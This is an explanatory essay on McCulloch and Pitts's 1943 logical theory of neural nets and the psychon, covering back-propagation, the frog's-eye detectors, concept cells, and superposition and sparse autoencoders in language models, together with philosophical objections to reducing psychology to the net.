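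The computer first finds a correction signal for the output unit, which is the error times the slope: 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. To get the signal for a hidden unit, it multiplies this by the weight of the connection between them and by the hidden unit's own slope:

- h₁: 0.125 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.094
- h₂: 0.125 × (−1) × 0.25 = −0.031

Each weight then changes by the receiving unit's signal times the sending unit's output. In practice the computer also multiplies this by a learning rate, which is 1 here. For simplicity, the threshold stays fixed.

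| Connection | Old weight | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| input to h₁ | 0 | +0.094 | 0.094 |
| input to h₂ | 0 | −0.031 | −0.031 |
| h₁ to output | 3 | +0.063 | 3.063 |
| h₂ to output | −1 | +0.063 | −0.938 |

With the new weights the network's output is 0.535, slightly closer to 1. Nobody specified what h₁ and h₂ should do. The method made h₁ more active because it excites the output unit, and h₂ less active because it inhibits that unit. With more layers, the computer repeats the same multiplication backward, one layer at a time.

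Back-propagation cannot work directly through formal neurons, because a small change in a weight usually makes no difference to whether an on-off unit fires, so the error does not show which way to move the weight. The unit's output has a slope of zero on both sides of the threshold and no slope at the threshold, where it jumps. Every correction signal includes the slope as a factor, so all the signals would be zero and no weight would change. The perceptron rule does not need slopes, but it works only for a unit whose correct output is known. *A Programmer's Guide to Cascaded Adaptive Combiners* (2026) explains that the perceptron converts its total to 0 or 1 before calculating the error, so the error is the same for a near miss as for a bad one. Engineers who want to train on-off units today usually treat them as graded during the backward calculation.

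Back-propagation has no guarantee like the perceptron's. It reduces the error step by step from the starting weights, and it can get stuck at a setting that is not the best. It is well regarded because it has worked well in practice.

### Designed nets and trained nets

McCulloch and Pitts began with a description and built a net to match it. In their net for the heat illusion, for example, they chose what each unit represented.

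People who train a network choose the number of units, the way the layers connect, the examples and the measure of error. Training then sets the weights. This replaced half of the 1943 method, constructing a net from a logical description, with a search that needs only examples. Networks could then be used for tasks that nobody knows how to describe in logic, such as recognising a face. The other half, calculating what a given net will do, still works, because anyone with the weights can compute the output for any input.

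Learning also adds to what a specification has to include. In the bell net, the list of connections is the same before and after the pairing, and only the state of M shows whether the net has learned. If the weights change, a list of them is out of date after the next example unless it comes with the rule for changing them. An artificial network can be specified this way, since its weights and training procedure are on record. But the record does not include a meaning for each unit, because no one had to write one down. Researchers have to find out by experiment what a hidden unit responds to, much as physiologists do with a nerve cell.

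## The firing of one neuron as a unit of thought

Physiologists find out what a nerve cell responds to by trying one stimulus after another. McCulloch thought logic had already supplied the general answer. In his view, every nerve impulse is a small proposition about its cause, and thoughts are built from such propositions.

### The psychon

In a lecture, McCulloch (1960), in *What Is a Number, that a Man May Know It*, recalled that as a young psychologist he had wanted to invent "a kind of least psychic event", the psychon. He set four conditions for it:

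1. It either happens or does not happen.
2. It happens only if its cause has happened, so its occurrence implies that the cause occurred.
3. It "proposes" this to later psychons, which was his way of saying that the information travels on.
4. Psychons combine into the equivalents of more complicated propositions about their causes.

McCulloch compared the psychon to the atom in chemistry and the gene in genetics. But as Abraham notes, he thought of the psychon as an event rather than a lasting object.

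In 1929, nerve impulses seemed to McCulloch to meet his conditions for a unit of thought. They satisfy the first condition because of the all-or-none law, which says that a neuron either fires fully or doesn't fire. They satisfy the second because a neuron fires only when its excitation reaches a threshold, so an impulse implies that enough excitation arrived. Axons pass impulses on to other cells, which combine them as logic gates do. For example, the firing of an AND unit implies that both of its inputs fired one time step earlier.

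In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts wrote that a psychon, or unit of thought, could be "no less than the activity of a single neuron". They called this activity "inherently propositional" and concluded that all mental events are intentional in the philosophical sense of being about something, as a belief that spring is coming is about spring. They used their claim about the psychon to argue that a specification of the net would give psychology everything it could achieve.

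### Describing, indicating and meaning

McCulloch conflates three claims when he talks of propositions. The weakest is that a proposition can describe a firing, since "neuron 3 fires at tick 5" is either true or false. A stronger claim is that the firing carries information about its cause, as smoke does about fire. The strongest is that the firing means something to the animal, as a belief does, and can therefore be right or wrong.

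The theorems of 1943 establish only that propositions can describe firing. They give a formula for each neuron and a net for each suitable formula, but the formula is a description used by the person studying the net. Shannon had already described electrical relays with the same logic, and nobody took that as evidence that telephone exchanges think.

How much we can infer about the world from a neuron's firing depends partly on facts outside the net. In McCulloch and Pitts's net for the heat illusion, the heat neuron fires after either a warm touch or a brief cold one. If the skin touches 99 warm objects for every brief touch of cold, 99 out of 100 firings follow warmth. If it touches only cold objects, none do, even though the net and its formulas are the same.

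The heat illusion is also a problem for the claim about meaning. If the heat neuron's firing means exactly what it implies, it means "warm, or briefly cold". That is true after a brief cold touch, so there is no illusion to explain. To call this an illusion, McCulloch and Pitts had to take the firing to mean only "hot", but nothing in the neuron's formula justifies choosing that half of the meaning.

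Many philosophers think that nothing can represent the world unless it can also misrepresent it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. McCulloch's second condition seems to leave no room for misrepresentation, because a psychon that implies its own cause always represents that cause correctly.

### Two objections and a defence

Piccinini quotes McCulloch to show how he got from logic to meaning. In his letter of about February 1943, McCulloch wrote that impulses share with propositions "the property of reference". That May, he told the Illinois Psychiatric Society that systems like our nervous system "necessarily" show the behaviour we call mental, including ideas. Piccinini objects that this treats a formal likeness as enough to produce mental properties, and he expects most readers to find the step fallacious. McCulloch and Pitts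 do not fill the gap in the 1943 paper, where they attribute the idea to "considerations impertinent to this argument" and leave them out.

According to Piccinini, McCulloch never explicitly asked how a physical state comes to have content, and writers on computational theories of mind took up the question only in the late 1960s. That excuses him a little, but philosophers had argued since the Middle Ages about how thoughts can be about things, and McCulloch knew medieval philosophy unusually well for a physiologist. He discusses Duns Scotus and William of Ockham at length in his lecture.

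Fitch, the Yale logician with whom McCulloch had discussed his ideas, raised a different objection in his 1944 review of the paper. He pointed out that the "logical calculus" of the title was not quite a calculus in the logician's sense. As Piccinini explains, a calculus needs a grammar, which determines which expressions are well formed, and a deductive system, which determines what can be derived from what. McCulloch and Pitts provided a grammar and a way of matching expressions to nets, but no deductive system.

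When a unit fires because units a and b fired, a physical process has taken the net from one state to the next. That process counts as an inference only if the earlier firings are premises and the later one is a conclusion, and McCulloch needed to show that they are.

The best defence of the view that single neurons have meaning appeals to what their signals are for. On teleological theories, the content of a mental representation depends at least partly on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Most supporters take a part's function to be whatever natural selection favoured it for. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood, and a signal can likewise have a function it fails to perform. If heat neurons persisted because they made an animal's ancestors pull away from hot things, their firing means "hot". Their firing after a brief cold touch is then false, so the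 heat felt can again be called an illusion.

However, the heat net also contains a relay and a stop detector, and it is far from obvious that each of their impulses has the function of representing something. Supporters of these theories also tend to accept that two physically identical creatures can have thoughts that refer to different things because their histories differ. If so, even a complete specification of the net would not be enough to determine the content.

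Dehghani suggests a more modest reading, in which an impulse counts as a claim about its causes only relative to an analyst's model of the net. This reading is easy to accept, but it no longer implies anything about the animal's mind.

### The frog's eye

Sixteen years after their paper on nets, McCulloch and Pitts helped study what some real nerve fibres respond to. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) describes recordings from the optic nerve, which carries signals from the retina to the brain. A frog has about a million light receptors in each eye but only half a million fibres in the nerve, and each fibre draws on many thousands of receptors. Earlier physiologists had mostly tested the frog's retina with small spots of light, which the group suspected were too simple to show what the cells do.

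They opened a small flap of bone to reach the nerve, or the part of the brain where it ends, the tectum. The frog lay still on a cork platform under a moist cloth, facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across. The experimenters held small objects against the inner surface with magnets and moved them about with a larger magnet outside. They looked for whatever made a fibre fire most, then changed everything else about the stimulus to see what mattered. They found four main kinds of fibre:

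| Fibre | What makes it fire | What has little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast detector | a sharp edge, moving or still, lighter or darker than the background | switching the general lighting on or off |
| Convexity detector | a small dark object, or the corner of a large one, moving into view | a straight edge, or a patterned background that moves as a whole |
| Moving-edge detector | any distinct edge that moves | an edge that stays still |
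| Dimming detector | a fall in brightness | a rise in brightness, which silences it |

The area that affected a fibre ranged from about 2 degrees across for contrast detectors to about 15 degrees for dimming detectors. Another small group of fibres seemed to measure how dark it was over a wide area. The main responses changed surprisingly little when the light was about 300 times dimmer.

The convexity detectors impressed the group most. They waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, and the fibre did not respond. Then they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph with a magnet and got an excellent response. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the response disappeared. If the object came into view and stopped, the fibre kept firing, but a tenth of a second of darkness ended the response permanently.

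Lettvin and colleagues said they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", but the name overstates what they do. The "bugs" in the experiments were mostly plain black disks, and the corner of a dark square also triggered a response. Dehghani says the fibre responds to a combination of size, darkness, shape, position and recent movement, which in a pond often means prey. He also warns against naming a cell after its best stimulus, since two cells can share a best stimulus and still respond differently to everything else.

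The experiment also did not show how the frog uses the signal, because the animal lay motionless and caught nothing. A passing fly would excite several kinds of fibre. The four main kinds end in four layers of the tectum, each containing a map of the retina aligned with the others. A tectal cell whose dendrite runs up through the layers could combine all four signals about one spot. None of the deeper tectal cells recorded behaved like any of the incoming fibres. So if anything in a frog amounts to the thought "food, there", it probably involves many fibres and the cells that combine them.

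Watching a freely moving frog would not settle the matter either. Frogs leap at any small object that moves like an insect, including a dangled piece of meat, and will starve among food that keeps still. "Bug", "food" and "small dark moving thing" all fit this behaviour. Teleological theories should determine which description is correct, but according to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, some thirty years of attempts have not satisfactorily met the objection that they do not.

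The study is strong evidence that one fibre can carry information about something fairly abstract, but it fits McCulloch's psychon less well. Lettvin and colleagues thought each fibre measures how much of a certain quality the stimulus has. A convexity detector, for example, fires more when an edge is more sharply curved. Such a measurement requires many impulses over time, whereas a psychon is a single event that either happens or doesn't.

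### Barlow's neuron doctrine

The physiologist Horace Barlow had also recorded from frog retinas. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalled that at first neither he nor his colleague Keffer Hartline believed much of what Lettvin's group reported. He later built a general theory on findings of this kind. In 1972 Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation*, asked how the firing of single neurons relates to what people experience, and stated his conclusions as five "dogmas":

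- The interactions between cells are the right level at which to explain behaviour.
- The senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
- Development and experience fit neurons to patterns that recur in the surroundings.
- Perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as a word does.
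- The faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its pattern is present.

Barlow kept McCulloch's idea that one neuron can stand for something, but he changed the unit from a single impulse to a cell whose rate of firing matters. Barlow's cells are also more like words than propositions, and it takes several to represent a scene.

In an extreme version of this idea, a separate cell represents each familiar person. People call such a cell a "grandmother cell", a name that goes back to a comic story Lettvin told his students around 1969. The opposite view is distributed coding, in which many cells together represent each thing and each cell helps represent many things.

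### Concept cells in people

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of patients with epilepsy to locate the source of their seizures. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used such electrodes to record from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. They showed each patient about 90 pictures. When a picture produced a response, they showed the patient more pictures of the same person or thing. They recorded 993 units, some of which combined several neighbouring cells. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different views of the same person or object.

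One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and her written name. Her face and her written name look nothing alike, so the unit was responding to who she was rather than how she looked. This is close to Barlow's idea of a neuron whose firing means about as much as a word.

A cell that responds to one picture in 90 is still not a grandmother cell, because it would probably respond to many others that nobody showed the patient. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo et al., 2006) estimated that roughly half a per cent of these cells respond to any one thing. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each cell should respond to some 50 to 150 of them. Very many cells must also respond to each thing, because the experimenters could sample only a handful in each patient and would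 otherwise hardly ever have found one that responded. A well-known unit that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*.

Later recordings showed that what a cell responds to can change quickly. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid encoding of new memories by individual neurons in the human brain*, had patients learn pairs of people and places, such as an actor at the Eiffel Tower. Some cells that had responded to only one member of a pair began to respond to the other after very few trials. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024), Dijksterhuis and colleagues found that cells that responded to a person's name became active again when a later "he" or "she" referred to that person.

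The pronoun result is the best evidence so far that these cells follow what someone is thinking about, since the word "she" can refer to many different people. The evidence is still correlational, because none of these experiments made a concept cell fire to see whether the patient would then think of the person.

### More features than units

Researchers can read and change the activity of every unit in an artificial network. They call a pattern of activity that represents something a "feature", and it is often spread over many units. A network can represent more features than it has units, which engineers call superposition.

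A toy network with four on-off units shows how. If each feature makes two of the units fire, there are six possible pairs, and so room for six features:

| Feature of the text | Units that fire |
|---|---|
| Korean | 1 and 2 |
| bridges | 1 and 3 |
| DNA sequences | 1 and 4 |
| apologies | 2 and 3 |
| recipes | 2 and 4 |
| computer code | 3 and 4 |

Someone who studied only unit 1 would find that it fires for Korean, bridges and DNA, three unrelated features. But six more units, each with a threshold of two and taking input from a different pair of the original units, can recover the features without error as long as only one feature is present at a time.

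When features occur together, detectors can fire for features that are absent. A recipe that includes an apology activates units 2, 3 and 4, so the detector for computer code also fires. Korean text about computer code activates all four units and sets off all six detectors. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, and most topics are absent from most sentences. The savings in units grow quickly with the size of the network, since 100 units taken five at a time give more than 75 million combinations, though many overlap too much to be useful.

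Units in real networks have graded activity, so a feature is a particular mixture of stronger and weaker activity across them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two units and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the networks kept two and dropped three. When each feature was rare, they stored all five, with some interference between them.

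### Extracting features from language models

Researchers usually separate the features again by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. It converts the activity of a layer into a much longer list of numbers, then rebuilds an approximation of the original activity from the list. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and lists with many nonzero numbers, so the autoencoder learns to represent the layer's activity at each moment with a few nonzero entries. Researchers then collect the texts that make a given entry large and look for what they have in common.

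In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues (2023) applied an autoencoder to a 512-unit layer of a small language model. One unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoder extracted more than 4,000 features from the layer, and many of them, such as one for DNA sequences, were much easier to label than the units.

Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active for the Golden Gate Bridge, both in photographs and in text in several languages. When they forced it to a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature affected the model's behavior. Evidence of this kind is missing for the Halle Berry cell. The feature was also spread over many units, which counts against the idea that a single unit carries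 meaning.

Since then, researchers have found serious problems with the method. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights of a large autoencoder and found that just 30 per cent of the features reappeared. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues describe a failure called absorption, in which a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. The label then looks right on most examples but fails without warning on others.

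The features have also disappointed in practical use. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that simple detectors trained directly on a model's activity recognised harmful requests better than detectors built from autoencoder features, and the team made the method a lower priority. The company still released Gemma Scope 2, a large set of autoencoders and related tools for its Gemma 3 models, in December 2025.

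*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 9 per cent of the features. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Being able to label a feature easily is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. Changing the feature and watching what the model does is a better test.

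*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives the strongest reason to doubt that a psychon can be found in these networks. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features that a first one had found, and it split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Larger autoencoders also tend to split broad features into narrower ones, so what counts as a single feature depends partly on the size of autoencoder the researcher chose.

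## The argument that the net gives all of psychology

The psychon is one step in the argument that closes the 1943 paper, under the heading "Consequences". McCulloch and Pitts did not number their steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. Activity in the net realizes every idea and every sensation.
2. No mental unit is smaller than the firing of one neuron.
3. The firing of a neuron is a proposition.
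4. The relations between firings are those of two-valued logic, in which every proposition is either true or false.
5. So a specification of the net gives psychology everything it can achieve.

McCulloch and Pitts meant their claim to hold for psychology "however defined", and they named introspective, behaviouristic and physiological psychology. Piccinini reads the passage as saying that their theory could reduce psychology to neurophysiology.

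### Testing the premises

McCulloch and Pitts called the first premise "apparent" and hardly argued for it. The hallucinations and delusions that they attributed to changes in the net show that ideas depend on the net, but not that they depend only on the net. Von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, his lecture at the Hixon Symposium in September 1948, described bodily processes that run partly outside the nerves, such as the control of blood pressure. A nerve transmits the pressure as impulses, other impulses make muscles contract, the contraction changes the flow of blood, and the new pressure acts on the nerve again. A list of neurons would leave out part of this loop. If moods depend on hormones in a similar way, a psychologist needs to know about the blood as well as the net. The premise would be much safer if it referred to "the brain and the rest of the body"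 instead of "the net".

The second premise only sets a lower limit, that no mental unit is smaller than a single firing. The smallest thought might take ten thousand neurons, and the argument would still hold because those neurons are part of the net. A more serious objection is that mental units could be smaller than a firing. If graded signals in dendrites affect what someone thinks, a specification that lists only on-off units, thresholds and connections is incomplete.

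McCulloch never showed that a neuron's firing means anything to the animal, so the third premise is doubtful. But the argument depends on this premise less than he thought. Someone who rejects it can still hold that the net determines everything psychologists study, and gives up only the claim that logic explains how thoughts come to be about things.

The fourth premise is true of formal neurons because McCulloch and Pitts designed them that way. They concluded that the "fundamental relations" in psychology are also those of two-valued logic, which does not follow. Suppose a net has a unit for "it has rained" that fires whenever a unit for "the street is wet" has fired. If a burst pipe wets the street, the net wrongly signals rain. Every unit has fired according to its rule, and two-valued logic correctly describes what happened in the net, but the inference from a wet street to rain is faulty.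 The logic of the units therefore does not determine whether a person thinks logically, thinks in terms of likelihoods, or hardly thinks at all.

Von Neumann doubted that ordinary logic was enough even for machines. Logicians ask whether a result can be reached in a finite number of steps, but an engineer also needs to know how many steps it takes and how often the parts fail. A machine that performs 10¹² operations on one problem needs parts that fail much less often than once in 10¹² operations. He expected a new logic that allowed for failures and had more in common with thermodynamics. By 1960 McCulloch himself was recommending a probabilistic logic for brains with unreliable neurons.

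Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow as stated, because a specification of the net does not include what the net is doing. Two people with identical nets could be thinking about different things because different neurons are firing. McCulloch and Pitts knew this, and wrote that the net provides the law for computing each state from the one before, so a fair reading adds the present state and the inputs. More seriously, the conclusion follows only if psychology only has to say which neurons fire and what makes them fire. McCulloch and Pitts never stated that premise, and many psychologists would reject it.

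### Fixing, predicting and explaining

The phrase "all that could be achieved" might mean that the net determines the mental facts, that it lets someone predict behaviour, or that it explains the mind.

If the net determines the mental facts, two people can differ in a thought or feeling only if their nets, or the activity in them, differ. The first premise supports this claim, provided that activity in the net is enough to realize an idea. But one can accept the claim without learning any psychology from it. Similarly, the position of every speck of ink on a page determines the wording of the text, but a list of those positions would be of little use to someone who cannot read the language.

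Prediction hardly depends on the argument. Anyone who knows the net, its present state and the coming inputs can use the firing rule alone to calculate the next state, and then the one after that. The result is a list of firings, including those of the neurons that drive the muscles. To predict behaviour from this list, one must also know how the body moves and how its movements change the surroundings, because those changes affect the next inputs. One must then identify what the person is doing, since the same arm movement can be a greeting or a way to stop a taxi.

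The premises give the least support to the claim that the net explains the mind. Suppose a brain contained three copies of one circuit, which compared their results after every operation and continued with the majority's. Von Neumann described this arrangement for computing machines. If a machine makes one error in 10¹⁰ operations, a problem that takes 10¹² operations will contain about 100 errors, and the answer will be worthless. Three machines together go wrong only if two of them err at the same operation, and the chance of this happening during the problem is about one in 33 million. A specification of the brain would list all three copies and every connection between them. One could use it to predict exactly what the brain does, but not to learn why there are three copies. That would require working out how the brain would have fared with only one.

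### What McCulloch and Pitts denied

The 1943 paper is also modest about what a specification can do. McCulloch and Pitts insisted that one can calculate a net's later states from its present state but not, in general, its earlier ones. When an OR unit fires, one or both of its inputs fired a moment earlier, but the firing does not show which. Loops add more uncertainty because they do not record when something happened. So even someone who knows the whole net and its present state usually cannot recover its past or its inputs.

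Piccinini suggests in a note that one can recover a net's past if it has no disjunctive (OR) connections, or if one knows what the neurons feeding those connections did. The first condition is not enough, because when an AND unit is silent, either or both of its inputs may have been silent. In Dehghani's three-unit net, x copies y, y copies z, and z fires if x was active and y was not. The net has no OR units and no outside inputs. Yet if only x is firing now, then one time step earlier either x and y were both firing or y alone was, and the present state does not show which.

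McCulloch and Pitts argued that because brains are nets, our knowledge of the world is "incomplete as to space and indefinite as to time". They thought this ignorance came with the abstraction that makes knowledge useful. An animal that responds to any sharp edge, for example, has to discard most of the detail about each one. As support, they mentioned that eyewitnesses contradict one another and that people's memories disagree with records made at the time. This is weak evidence, because almost any theory of memory would lead us to expect the same.

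McCulloch and Pitts also denied that one can work out the net from behaviour. Many imaginable nets would produce any given sample of behaviour, and only one of them is in the patient's head. They called this the crux of the psychiatrist's ignorance. Psychologists who study only behaviour can therefore never arrive at the specification that is supposed to give them everything, and anatomists would have to provide it. In the discussion after von Neumann's lecture, McCulloch said that until the last year or two he had had no physiological reason to ask an anatomist for the precise detail of any structure, and was only now beginning to need it.

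### "For prognosis, history is never necessary"

McCulloch and Pitts offered psychiatrists the comfort that "for prognosis, history is never necessary". In a formal net, the present state and future inputs determine everything that follows, so if two patients have the same net in the same state, how each of them got there makes no difference to their future. The remark was aimed at psychoanalysts, who built their treatment on the patient's past. According to Kay, McCulloch considered psychoanalysis a "delusion" and had no psychoanalytic projects in his department at Illinois.

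The remark is correct about formal nets, but it is poor advice to a psychiatrist because no psychiatrist knows the state of a patient's net. In the net that learns to salivate at a bell, a memory unit M stays active once bell and food have coincided. Two animals with this net can look alike while the bell is silent, even if M is active in only one of them. An observer who can see M can predict what each animal will do when the bell sounds. Otherwise, the observer should ask whether the animal has ever heard the bell at mealtimes, since history is useful evidence about any part of the state that one can't observe.

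The remark also covers only prognosis, the forecast of how an illness will develop. A psychiatrist who wants to know how the illness began does need the history. According to McCulloch and Pitts, the history often can't be inferred from the net's present state, so the psychiatrist may have to get it from records or other people.

### Purpose as feedback

McCulloch and Pitts thought that feedback could account for purpose, which seems hard to explain by earlier causes because it concerns something that has not happened yet. They wrote that a system behaves purposively if it responds to the difference between its input and some activity inside the net in a way that reduces the difference. They concluded that the purposes of the mind, as well as its ideas, are "rigorously deducible from present neurophysiology".

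The idea came from Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, who published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* in 1943. Kay traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns, in which they concluded that both the plane and the human gunner had to correct their course by feedback. McCulloch told the Illinois Psychiatric Society about this work in May 1943. Piccinini recounts that McCulloch presented it as an answer to the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who had looked for the place of value in a world of fact.

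A small net shows how the definition works. Let G be a loop whose activity stands for the target "warm", and let s be a receptor that fires when the room is warm. One more unit, u, controls a heater:

u(t+1) = G(t) AND NOT s(t)

While the room is cold, u fires and the heater runs. Once the room is warm, s fires and u stops firing. By McCulloch and Pitts's definition, the system has the purpose of keeping the room warm.

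Now suppose we connect u to a cooler instead. The units, thresholds and connections stay the same, but each firing of u makes the room colder, and the difference between target and input never shrinks, so the system does not satisfy the definition. Whether the net behaves purposively therefore depends on what its output does in the world, which we cannot deduce from the net. McCulloch and Pitts could reasonably reply that a full description should include the heater and the room, but they would then be giving up the claim that the net is enough.

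The philosopher Richard Taylor raised a different problem in 1950. People look for things that don't exist, and a nonexistent object can't provide feedback. The 1943 definition is less vulnerable to this objection than one that mentions only behaviour, because it compares the input with activity inside the net, which can occur without the object. But that activity must then stand for the missing object, so this defence relies on an account of meaning that McCulloch and Pitts did not have. Even if feedback explains purpose, it does not explain value, since a torpedo can home in on a ship whether or not sinking the ship is good.

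### Different nets for the same job

The best-known objection to reducing psychology to neuroscience, which philosophers developed from the 1960s, is that different mechanisms can do the same job. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that pain cannot be one particular physical state of the brain, because an octopus can presumably feel pain although its brain is very unlike ours. Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in 1974. Economists have laws about money, but coins, banknotes and strings of shells have nothing physical in common that a physicist could use to restate those laws. Both men were functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of. Piccinini notes that the 1943 theory was an important motivation for functionalism.

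Putnam later gave an example of why the difference matters to explanation. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. One could in principle calculate this from the positions of all the atoms in the peg and the board, but the explanation is that both are rigid and the peg's diagonal is longer than an inch. Unlike the atomic calculation, which applies to a single peg, this explanation also applies to pegs of wood, steel or ice.

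Defenders of the 1943 claim can rightly reply that someone who has either of the two nets for XOR can calculate what it does, and will get the same answer for both. Multiple realizability means that one cannot infer the net from its function, as McCulloch and Pitts said themselves, but one can still infer the function from the net. So the objection does not weaken the claims that the net fixes the mental facts and allows prediction. It does count against the claim that a specification of the net explains the mind, because much of the specification is irrelevant to what different people, or people and octopuses, have in common.

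The philosopher Jaegwon Kim proposed a compromise in which neuroscientists would explain human pain and octopus pain differently. But the same difficulty can arise within one animal. At the symposium, the biologist Paul Weiss objected to von Neumann that a nervous system keeps producing much the same result after experimenters have altered its pathways in unforeseeable ways. Von Neumann answered that a design can guard against disturbances in general without anticipating each one. Armour plate, for example, stops any shell below a certain force, even one fired from a new kind of gun. This shows how a net could keep working after damage, but the explanation refers to a range of working nets, and a specification describes only one.

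Piccinini warns against taking the objection too far. In *The Computational Theory of Cognition* he complains that people also used the 1943 idea, without adequate justification, to defend psychology's independence from neuroscience. He still holds that the brain contains mechanisms at several levels, which process variables according to rules, and that different physical materials could carry those variables. On this view psychologists and neuroscientists study the same mechanisms, so neither can ignore the other.

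### Task, method and hardware

David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, gave another reason why wiring is not enough. In his book *Vision*, published in 1982, he argued that to understand any information-processing system, one must describe it at three levels:

- the task: what the system computes, and why
- the method: how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other
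- the hardware: the physical parts that carry out the steps

Marr used a cash register as an example. Its task is addition because that fits how shopping works, where buying nothing should cost nothing and the order in which the cashier enters the goods should not affect the total. The register's method could use decimal or binary digits, and its hardware could be gears or transistors.

The specification of a neural net can leave out what the net is used for. The same XOR net can give the last digit of the sum of two binary digits in an adding machine, or turn on a staircase lamp when the switches at the top and bottom are in different positions. To know whether the net is adding or lighting the stairs, one has to trace where its output goes and see what depends on it.

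A patient analyst who had the net, the body and the surroundings may well be able to work out both the task and the method. If so, a specification of the net would give psychologists excellent data, but they would still have most of their work to do.

By 1948 McCulloch was close to this view himself. In the discussion of von Neumann's lecture, he said he envied von Neumann for having a blueprint of what his machines were supposed to do and how, which are Marr's task and method. Psychiatrists, by contrast, had "an alien, or enemy's, machine" that was producing wrong answers, and they did not know exactly what it was for. He added that a theory of what nets can compute is not enough to explain how a particular brain performs a particular operation, and that this requires the wiring diagram. So McCulloch thought it necessary to know both the machine's purpose and its wiring, a more cautious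 position than the one he had published five years earlier.

### Meaning and experience

The objections from multiple realizability and from Marr's levels concern explanation. According to two stronger objections, the net does not determine all the mental facts.

Putnam's 1975 argument about meaning can be applied to two people whose nets match neuron for neuron. One lives on Earth, and the other lives on a planet where the lakes contain a different liquid that looks and tastes just like water. When they say "water", they are talking about different liquids, although nothing in their heads differs. If Putnam is right, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, which a specification of the net doesn't include.

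Fodor replied in 1980 that psychologists can do without this difference. Both people reach for a glass when they are thirsty, and the same account of their inner states explains why. If psychology needs only what the two have in common, the 1943 conclusion still holds. But McCulloch and Pitts also wanted to explain how mental events come to be about things in the world, and accepting Fodor's reply means giving up that aim.

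The other objection concerns experience. In 1982 Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. If so, the physical facts left something out. The net for the heat illusion has a similar gap. One can calculate the tick at which the heat neuron fires, but McCulloch and Pitts assumed that its activity implies a sensation of heat. If they had swapped the labels on the heat and cold neurons, the calculation would have been the same.

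Some philosophers answer that Mary gains an ability, such as imagining red, and not a new fact. Jackson later gave up the conclusion he drew from the story. McCulloch and Pitts could also reply that they promised only what psychology could achieve. If no science can convey what red looks like to someone who has never seen it, a specification of the net is no worse than any other scientific description. This reply protects their claim but makes it less impressive, because it leaves open whether the net gives the whole truth about the mind.

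### A trivial and a radical doctrine

Neuroscientists and philosophers still make claims much like the 1943 claim. In *A Neuron Doctrine in the Philosophy of Neuroscience*, Gold and Stoljar (1999) collected examples from Francis Crick, David Hubel, Barlow and others, and especially from the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland. They used "neuron doctrine" to mean the view that a successful theory of the mind will be solely neuroscientific, and argued that this view is ambiguous.

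In the trivial doctrine, "neuroscience" means cognitive neuroscience, which may combine the biology of the brain with any useful concepts from psychology or linguistics. The doctrine then means that the mind is a biological phenomenon and that science will explain whatever can be explained about it. Nearly all scientists in the field accept this. In the radical doctrine, "neuroscience" means only the anatomy, physiology and chemistry of the nervous system. If that doctrine is true, these sciences will one day explain the mind on their own, and current theories in psychology and linguistics are placeholders. For example, many linguists explain speech by unconscious knowledge of rules, and doubt that anyone can translate those rules into statements about neurons. If the radical doctrine is true, they must either translate the rules or expect biologists to discard their theory.

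Gold and Stoljar think the doctrine is popular because people defend the trivial version and then draw conclusions from the radical one. A typical argument is that the mind is the brain, neuroscience is the science of the brain, and so neuroscience alone will explain the mind. But even if one thing is made of another, it doesn't follow that we should explain it in those terms. An earthquake consists of the movements of countless particles, but a sensible explanation of it would not list them. Gold and Stoljar also conclude that neither the unity of science nor Eric Kandel's research on simple learning in the sea slug *Aplysia* supports the radical doctrine.

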